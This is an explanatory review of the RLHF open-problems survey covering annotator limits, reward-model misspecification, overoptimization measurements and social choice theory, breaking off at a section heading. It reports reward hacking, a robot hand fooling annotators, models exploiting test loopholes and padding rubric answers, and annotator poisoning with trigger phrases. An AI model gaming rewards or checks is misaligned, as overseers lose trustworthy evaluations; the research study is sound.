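Several of the tractable problems concern who the annotators are and how they work. Studies had found ChatGPT models more politically biased after RLHF. Casper and colleagues said the exact cause was unclear, but noted that OpenAI had selected annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers. They knew of no public research on how the wording of annotators' instructions affects the result. They also warned that an annotator could attack a model by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears, which could teach the model to misbehave when it sees that phrase. Nobody had shown how feasible this was for RLHF, though a similar attack on models trained to follow instructions had needed very few examples.

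Annotators also may not see everything that matters. In an early OpenAI experiment, people watched a flat image of a simulated robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to them. Casper and colleagues call this problem tractable because a developer can show annotators more.

More information does not help annotators when a task is too hard for them to judge. In one study the survey cites, annotators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. In another, people overlooked security flaws that a coding assistant had introduced. The survey classifies this problem as fundamental because avoiding it would mean giving up the human judgements that RLHF relies on. It gives the same label to the risk that models mislead annotators, which later research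 on sycophancy examined in more detail.

The other two fundamental problems here are trade-offs. Long conversations are expensive to judge, so developers on a limited budget tend to favour short ones. Choosing the better of two answers is the easiest kind of feedback to give, but it carries little information. In the survey's example, annotators always recognise that an answer of type A is worth 1. An answer of type B is worth 10, but they recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise think it worthless.

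If the annotators scored the answers, B would average 0.4 × 10 = 4 and A would average 1, but when they compare the two, they choose A 60% of the time. A reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices puts A ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The gap would be the same if B were worth 1,000 instead of 10. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02 and a reference model that assigns both answers equal probability, the best policy would make A several hundred million times as probable as B. Casper and colleagues describe the general result as a policy with high median performance instead of high average performance.

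The reversal in this example depends on annotators always choosing the answer that looks better to them. If they instead choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, with the values they perceive as the scores, they pick B almost every time they recognise its worth and 27% of the time when they don't (σ(−1) ≈ 0.27). B then wins about 56% of comparisons (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.27), and the reward model ranks it first, but by only about 0.25 points. In both versions, the comparisons lose most of the information about how much better B is.

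Asking for scores would restore some of that information, but people use scales inconsistently, as Ustalov had described. The order of the examples also influences their scores, and scoring takes more effort than choosing. Researchers in robotics had tried a slider on which people mark how strongly they prefer one option, but this requires a more elaborate model of how each person answers.

### Why reward modelling is doubly misspecified

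Casper and colleagues call the standard way of fitting a reward model "doubly-misspecified" because they see misspecification at two levels. In statistics, a model is misspecified when its form cannot match the process that produced the data, so more data only brings it closer to the best fit that form allows.

The first problem is that an individual's values are hard to represent with a reward function. The standard formulation assumes that a person has a fixed reward function and that feedback is that function plus noise. But people's preferences change over time and depend on circumstances that the text in front of them does not include. Researchers had also shown that a wrong assumption about how people make decisions can lead a system to infer the wrong goals. "Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" classifies this problem as fundamental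 but calls the classification marginal, since better models of people would help in practice.

The second level is society, where people's preferences differ. The survey reports that in the OpenAI and Anthropic studies, annotators agreed with one another and with researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. A single reward function follows the majority's preferences, and collecting more comparisons of the usual kind does not solve this. The survey cites a proof that a mixture of several reward functions cannot be recovered from pairwise choices without further context, such as who made each choice. Once a developer knows the different preferences, combining them is a problem for social choice theory.

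Another appendix of the survey gives a revised formula for collecting feedback. The new version draws annotators from a varied population, gives each judgement its own context, and separates what the model produced from what the annotator saw. It describes the process better, but the survey does not derive a training method from it.

### The policy and joint training

Even a perfect reward model would not guarantee a good policy. A model can learn a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training, and then pursue it competently in new situations where the two differ. The survey classifies this problem as fundamental because the conditions of use always differ from those of training.

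The survey's claim that RLHF encourages models to seek power has the weakest support. It relies on theoretical results about optimal reinforcement learning agents, which tend to gain from keeping more options open. The survey's example for language models is a chatbot with an incentive to steer people away from difficult subjects. That incentive exists only if one answer affects the next question. In the simpler description that Kaufmann and colleagues gave, a whole answer is a single action and nothing follows it, so steering would not increase the model's reward. The argument applies better to agents that act over many steps.

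One of the tractable problems is mode collapse, a loss of variety in the model's outputs. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for always giving the highest-scoring answer, not for giving each answer in proportion to how likely it is to be right. This is sometimes desirable, since a model that is 90% sure of a "yes" does better to say "probably" every time than to say "yes" nine times and "no" once. But OpenAI had reported that RLHF made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers were right.

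The last two problems arise because the policy produces the answers that annotators judge next. If the reward model overrates a feature, the policy produces more answers with that feature. A feature that the reward model underrates disappears from the data, so annotators can no longer correct the error. Fresh judgements help, but developers must decide how often to collect them. Collecting them too often wastes information in the earlier judgements, but if developers wait too long, the policy moves to answers that the reward model scores unreliably.

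### Measuring reward hacking

Reward hacking is the best-measured problem on the list. When the survey appeared, the main source was an OpenAI paper from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far one can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Measuring this with people would have taken too many judgements, so they replaced the annotators with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model and whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

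They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

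The constants α and β are fitted to each experiment, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly it erodes. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks 1 point above its starting level at d = 2 and returns to that level at d = 4. The divergence, d², is log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n, so the score peaks at about 150 answers and the gain disappears by about 24 million.

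Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then tested it on up to 60,000, and it correctly predicted the results they had not yet seen.

Their other results bear on advice that developers still follow:

- Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.
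- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not exploit the proxy more. The survey cites a study of other environments in which more capable agents hacked their rewards more, so two sizes are too few to settle the matter.
- The KL penalty worked like stopping early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

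They explained the curves with Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Part of the effect comes from noise in the proxy. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, choosing answers with high proxy scores selects for noise as much as for quality, so only half of the apparent gain is real. Under the usual assumptions about noise, however, this can slow the true score's rise but never reverse it.

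Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so even when answers become much longer than readers want. Their formula also suggests why fresh feedback helps. Dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score, provided the constants stay the same across rounds.

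The experiment treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it leaves out any difference between what annotators choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues considered this the main limitation of their work. The gold model and the proxies were also versions of GPT-3, so they may share errors that people would notice.

### Measurements since the survey

Removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the shape of the curve is better established than the exact equation. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

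Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They assume that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and no method can learn from them which of the remaining answers are good. So the gain over an average answer cannot exceed that of the best answer in the data, which leads to the limit

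$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 allow 5.2. Five hundred times the data raises the ceiling by little more than a third. The formula also gives developers a rule for K, which should grow with the logarithm of M. Each doubling of the comparisons then justifies the same small extra distance from the reference model.

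Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators and trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. Log M without the square root accounted for 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. In the tests without noise, the square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The evidence is therefore strong for diminishing returns but weaker for the exact curve. The experiments selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model without training a policy, and the paper lists tests with human preferences as future work.

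Hardly anyone has run such tests. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that nearly all earlier studies used a stand-in for human raters, because people are expensive and cannot supply scores quickly enough to follow a training run. Its own "non-synthetic" test used GPT-4o to imitate people. The human judgements that Stiennon and colleagues collected on summaries, and the smaller set for AlpacaFarm, remain valuable because such data is rare.

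Newer training methods have produced new versions of the problem. For open-ended questions, some developers now write a rubric for each prompt, listing what a good answer should contain, and have a language model, the verifier, judge which items an answer satisfies. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from the data company Scale AI. Every 25 training steps, they counted how many of the rubric items the verifier had newly begun to credit were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models.

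| Verifier used in training | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak verifier typically erred by accepting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely touched on the right topic. The strong verifier made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

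A better verifier could not make up for a poor rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the same study, the trained model's answer was better on 85.8% of prompts when judged by the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, so the model learned to include more, and its answers became less concise and less accurate. All the judges were language models, but the two groups disagreed too widely for small errors of judgement to explain the difference.

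Models can exploit automatic checks too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version of it trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This is a single comparison within one model family. The paper also argues against combining such figures with those for learned reward models into a single rate, because a program that cheats its tests and a chatbot that pads its answers fail in different ways.

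One remedy Casper and colleagues mentioned was to train several reward models and watch for disagreement among them. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because their members share systematic errors.

### What the laboratories had already published

Casper and colleagues wrote that research and product teams knew about many of RLHF's shortcomings, but that there had been little public work to "formally systematize" them.

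The OpenAI paper supports the first half. Gao and colleagues described the effect as "frequently observed, but not carefully measured". They wrote in one footnote that very long answers, even where people would prefer short ones, were a real problem in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup. In another, they wrote that one of their results on reward model size contradicted other internal findings. They gave no data for either claim, so OpenAI evidently knew more than it had published.

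But OpenAI had described the robotic hand in a 2017 blog post, and Stiennon and colleagues' results on reward hacking had been public since 2020. Most of the survey's evidence on this point came from publicly available work.

Outsiders lacked a single account of the problems. The closest was *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, an online post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-wrote the survey. Segerie described it as a distillation of many comments and posts, and was not satisfied with how it was organised. The claim therefore holds as Casper and colleagues worded it. The public record does not support a stronger charge that the laboratories hid the main problems, though the footnotes show that some of the evidence stayed inside the laboratories.

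### The disclosure list

The survey ends with eleven things that a company using RLHF for high-stakes applications should tell the public or an auditor:

| Part of the process | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | The pretraining data; how the company chose and trained annotators; how it chose the examples they judged; the type of feedback; quality checks and agreement between annotators |
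| Reward model | The loss function and how it treats disagreement; results of testing the reward model |
| Policy | Results of testing the policy, including for risky abilities such as deception |
| Safety measures | Internal and external audits; expected risks and failures; plans for monitoring and correcting failures after release |

Testing should include red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. Casper and colleagues expected the objection that disclosure helps competitors or criminals, and replied that a company can often describe a safety measure without explaining how to build the model. When it can't, it can show the details to an auditor in private. The list does not include annotators' pay, although the survey cites a report that OpenAI paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour for distressing work.

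By this standard the InstructGPT paper did rather well and the announcement of ChatGPT did badly.

For most major releases, companies now publish a system card or model card that describes the model's testing and risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the broadest check on such disclosures, found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but give limited detail about the methods. They were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. This suggests that, of the items on the survey's list, companies best meet the one on testing the policy, at least in outline, and do much worse on those about data and what happens after release. The comparison is only approximate, because the index was not designed around that list.

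The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, because the team made several of its 100 indicators more demanding, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The 2025 index also scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time. But some of the decline is clear, since Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model and Google was late with the documents for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

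Evidence from 2026 supports this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models whose parameters anyone can download and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Between 2025 and 2026, progress in reporting incidents after release was moderate among the leading companies and limited among the rest, according to the nonprofit Partnership on AI.

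### Replies from RLHF's developers

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, had defended the work six months before the survey appeared. In a phrase that Casper and colleagues quote, he called RLHF a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems. He had expected simple versions to run into trouble, mainly because people find it hard to evaluate the consequences of a system's actions. But in 2017 many researchers doubted that training on expensive human judgements was practical, and few would work on the flaws of a method that nobody had built. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed the same techniques.

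Christiano also answered critics who thought the research had done harm. Some argued that RLHF hides a model's faults and so gives developers a false sense of security. He replied that it makes realistic failures easier to produce and study. Others argued that RLHF had made ChatGPT a commercial success and so sped up a race between companies. He thought that the chat format and easy access mattered much more, and that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect, though OpenAI has never published the comparison that would settle this.

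Stephen Casper and his coauthors did not dispute that RLHF was meant as a first step, but they were concerned that the industry had stopped there. When they announced the survey, they wrote that RLHF's contribution to making models more capable had come to overshadow its contribution to safety.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), published the same month, concedes the most serious point, that techniques such as RLHF rely on people's ability to supervise AI and "will not scale to superintelligence", meaning systems much smarter than people. This is the extreme case of the survey's problem of tasks too hard for annotators to judge. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team planned to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, and eventually to build an automated researcher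 that would do much of the work.

Leike was in a good position to judge RLHF's limits. He had spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and on recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants trained in a similar way help people judge difficult outputs (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described the problem as one of supervising AI on hard tasks. Described this way, the problem arises sooner, because a task can be too hard for people to judge long before a system is smarter than they are.

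Casper and colleagues therefore agreed with OpenAI about the limit and differed mainly about what could overcome it. They also recommended AI assistance for annotators, but did not think it could be a complete solution, because someone must first make sure that the assistant is trustworthy. In experiments they cited, people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases, depending on the task.

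A more general objection is that many of the 23 problems are not specific to RLHF. Casper and colleagues accept this, describing some as problems of machine learning at large and others as problems of aligning any AI system with people. They even write that the inability of one reward function to represent a diverse society is a limitation of AI alignment itself, not of RLHF in particular. The two problems they single out as rather unique to RLHF, which concern training a reward model and a policy together, are both tractable. The later findings on DPO, rubrics and automatic checks strengthen the objection, since developers who moved away from RLHF still faced reward hacking.

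A fault that RLHF shares with another training method gives a developer no reason to prefer that other method, but it still matters to someone deciding whether a model trained with RLHF is safe enough to release. The survey focuses mostly on the second decision. It also identifies a danger specific to RLHF. Because the method optimises for people's approval, its failures will tend to be ones that people struggle to notice.

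The objection is more serious for the survey's proposed remedy. The survey recommended several layers of protection, including adversarial testing, outside audits and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, so that one layer catches what another misses. That works only if the layers fail in different ways, and the survey acknowledged that such layers may be hard to find when so many of the problems are common to all of machine learning.

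## Whose preferences count: social choice theory enters, 2023 to 2026

Casper and colleagues had listed the use of a single reward function among RLHF's fundamental problems and left the question of how to combine different people's preferences to social choice theory. Five months later, in December 2023, social choice researchers met people who train language models at a workshop in Berkeley, California, called Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety.

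Lambert, who had been teaching RLHF for a year, went mainly to talk to a few scientists he knew would be there. He later wrote in Interconnects that "I had no idea there were entire subfields of economics" devoted to problems he was working on. The preference-learning workshop at ICML that summer had listed social choice theory, so researchers in a neighbouring community already knew of it.

### The position paper and its proposals

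The workshop led to *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024), an ICML paper by twelve people from computer science, philosophy, mathematics and climate research, including Lambert. They asked who should give feedback, in what form, how developers should combine it, and whether everyone needs the same AI system. Nobody can ask everyone a system affects, so they suggested using research on citizens' assemblies to pick a small group that represents the population, or letting people elect representatives.

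For combining the feedback, they proposed three main designs:

- A jury ranks the same set of answers, and a voting rule that the developer has chosen on purpose merges the rankings before the reward model sees them.
- A model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer simulates the ratings of a representative population and combines those.
- The system holds a simulated election each time someone uses it. It generates many candidate answers, predicts how a representative group would judge them, and returns the winner, or several winners as a list.

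Unlike InstructGPT's reward function, the simulated designs take account of who is judging, but they depend on guessing a person's opinions from a few characteristics. A jury costs several times as much as a single annotator. The paper is a research agenda and tests none of the designs.

### Arrow's theorem

Modern social choice theory began with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Each person ranks at least three options, and a rule turns these rankings into one ranking for the group. Arrow set four conditions:

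1. The rule works for any rankings people may have.
2. The group's ranking covers every option and contains no cycles.
3. If everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
4. The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order A and B, whatever they think of C. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that the only rules meeting all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group's ranking follows one person's strict preferences whatever the others want.

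The theorem does not make RLHF impossible. A reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking has no cycles, and no single annotator dictates it. It must therefore break another condition, and in the simplest case it breaks independence. Conitzer and colleagues report that this is the usual way out: to avoid dictators and people with vetoes, a rule must let opinions about C affect the order of A and B. Many rules do so, and they disagree. The paper gives an example with 23 voters:

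| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each option wins under one of three voting rules. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff drops C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, and a method called ranked pairs discards the narrowest one, so B wins.

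Arrow's theorem also leaves out much that matters for RLHF. It concerns rankings, so it does not cover rules that use the strength of people's preferences, and it does not address whether the annotators represent anyone else.

### Two small elections

RLHF applies a voting rule too, and two small examples show which.

Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every answer wins half its comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, although the real split is two to one. With equal scores, the KL penalty keeps the policy identical to the reference model, so the rankings have no effect on how often each answer appears.

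*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, for general preferences, the probability that the data contain such a cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows. How often real annotators produce a cycle depends on how much their views have in common.

Now suppose 100 people compare every pair equally often. Of these, 55 rank the answers A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and the same majority prefers A to C, while everyone prefers B to C. The average win rates are

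$$A:\ \frac{0.55+0.55}{2}=0.55\qquad B:\ \frac{0.45+1}{2}=0.725\qquad C:\ \frac{0.45+0}{2}=0.225$$

If C's score is set at 0, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A about 0.99 and B about 1.52, so it ranks B first although most people prefer A.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 45% | 63% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |

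Each prediction is wrong, but each answer's average is right. B's two predictions add up to 145%, as its real results do. This holds for any such fit in which the scores are free to take any value. With n answers, the best scores r satisfy

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{z\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\text{average win rate of } y$$

for every answer y. A higher score always means a higher average on the left, so the scores must rank the answers by their average win rates. The Borda count produces the same order: B has 145 points here, A has 110 and C has 45. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, decades before Bradley and Terry.

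The fit also breaks independence in this example. If C is removed, A beats B by 55 to 45, even though nobody's preference between the two has changed.

B is not obviously the wrong choice, though, because nobody ranks it last, while 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable answers over those with narrow majority support. They also report the standard objection that it rewards blandness. Whether choosing B is a fault depends on whether the aim is majority rule or compromise.

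Developers can switch from one view to the other without noticing, through what looks like data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the rest as noise. In the example, this would record A as beating B every time, which would change the winner to A. This is a different voting rule, named after Copeland, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

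The winner also depends on which answers are in the set. Suppose we add eight paraphrases of A, and people have no consistent preference among the nine versions. Each version of A now wins 51% of its comparisons on average and B wins 50.5%, so A ranks first. Language models often produce near-copies like these. In 2025, Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. Their correction works, but someone must first choose how to measure closeness.

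### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had applied the link with the Borda count to RLHF in the same month as the Berkeley workshop. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator applied.

They describe an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit when the chatbot includes this information and the other 20% each gain 20 units, the average gain is 3.2 units per user. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out, so RLHF trains the chatbot to omit it.

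Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the ranking matches average benefit under some conditions, the main one being that hidden context shifts people's ratings of every answer in the same random way. But in general, no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer, which widens where judges disagree. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They then checked which answers the reward models preferred for jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful replies:

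| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain came from judging answers by the low end of the range. Without that caution, the same model preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time, more often than the standard model did. Such caution is appropriate for jailbreaks, but on a political question it would also count against answers that some people value and others dislike. The researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

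An annotator who knows how ratings are combined can also gain by misreporting. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, an annotator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating makes the average 5, while a rating of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to what this annotator wants. Using the median removes the incentive, since it stays at 6 either way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give nobody a reason to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. These results concern incentives and do not show that paid annotators vote strategically in practice.

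### Asking more people

Little of this would matter in practice if people mostly wanted the same things from a chatbot. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) examined whether they do. The researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. In late 2023 the participants filled in a survey about themselves, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, but the researchers asked that some conversations be about values or controversial subjects. They rated up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike OpenAI's annotators, they had no instructions on what a good answer was.

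The models' ranking depended on who was asked and on the subject. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial subjects and poorly on ordinary requests. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance.

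Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group picks the model for everyone. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model with lower ratings from the wider population. Groups made up only of men, or only of white people, tended to choose models that left the people they excluded worse off. A group of 100 white Americans chose models that served the whole population slightly better on average than those a representative group chose, but that average hid worse results for non-white Americans.

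No model won a majority. The most popular model in the American sample had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others. Chance would give 25%, and two similar good models would split the vote, so this figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than the shifts between groups. The participants were also more Western and more educated than the world's population.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Meta, found a problem that arises before any voting rule is applied. For the study, the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers, three of them written to reflect different values. For example, one answer might emphasise religion and tradition,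 while another might emphasise reason and social change. In every country, people's choices spread widely across these values.

In English, almost all the answers of 21 language models leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, in a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, the set contained no traditional answer 85% of the time on average. The comparison is inexact because people chose among prepared answers, while the models wrote freely and GPT-4o classified the results. But a person offered four versions of the same view cannot reveal a preference for another, and no method of counting votes can recover that preference.

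Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the share of sets that included a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. From these sets, standard training methods learned preferences that they had failed to learn from PRISM's original answers. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had a single judge, but at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers in Community Alignment, so researchers can at least see how opinion divides.

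### How far the result can fall short

Theorists meanwhile measured how much a population can lose when a developer sees only comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user gets a benefit u between 0 and 1 from each answer, and prefers x to y with probability

$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

where η measures how consistently people choose the answer that benefits them more. With η = 5, a user picks the better answer 99% of the time if the difference is 1, and 62% of the time if it is 0.1. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst case.

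If each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

For η = 5, this is about 2.5, so some populations would get only 39% of the benefit they could have had. The loss arises because σ flattens out, so someone who would gain enormously from an answer is hardly more likely to choose it than someone who would gain a fair amount.

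When η is large and the policy can move freely, the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about twice this minimum. When the policy has to stay near the reference model, their distortion can grow exponentially with η, and it can be unbounded if the two answers in each pair are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues proved that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, stays close to the minimum in all these settings.

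Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy, without assigning scores to answers. In the three-person cycle, it gives each answer a probability of one third. In the election with 100 people, it always answers A, because A beats every other answer. This gives 45 people their last choice, while RLHF picks the compromise. Nash learning still has the better worst-case guarantee, because that guarantee limits how badly a method can do across all possible populations and does not rank the methods for a particular one.

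Collecting slightly more information may help as much as a new algorithm. A developer that collects only one comparison per person cannot tell whether people are indifferent between two answers or evenly split, with half strongly preferring each. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of people in the population. The developer could then optimise for whichever notion of the common good it chose.

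### When everyone agrees and the reward model does not

When a Bradley–Terry model can give each answer any score, the fitted scores always respect unanimity. If every annotator prefers answer A to answer B, A also wins at least as often as B against every other answer, so A scores at least as high. Real reward models, however, compute scores from features of the text. In 2024 Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank B above A even when every annotator prefers A.

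*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives a simple example of how features restrict a ranking. Suppose three answers differ in one feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted sum can only rank them upwards or downwards, so it cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings, including any that puts the answer with value 1 first. With more features and more answers, one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons. A few comparisons between very different answers can dominate the fit and put two similar answers in the wrong order, even though nobody disputed their order.

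In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved that this failure persists even with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width. Hundreds of annotators rarely agree unanimously, so Hollender and Kraiczy suggested treating written principles as the voters, an idea Conitzer and colleagues had also raised. If those principles were helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one answer could be better than another on all three and still get a lower score.

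Both groups offer repairs:

- Hollender and Kraiczy change the data. If the comparisons cover every direction in which answers can differ equally, and the two answers in each pair are equally far apart, a weighted-sum reward model respects unanimity again. It can still go against majorities.
- Nasipuri and colleagues add a correction to each answer's score, just large enough to respect unanimous choices and as many majorities as cycles allow. New answers have no correction, so they also penalise the underlying reward model for errors. On one real dataset this reduced its violations by 16% compared with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

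All the impossibility proofs use specially constructed examples. They show that ordinary training can produce a reward model that contradicts a unanimous judgement, but not how often this happens with large reward models, which learn their own features.

### The Pluralistic Alignment workshops

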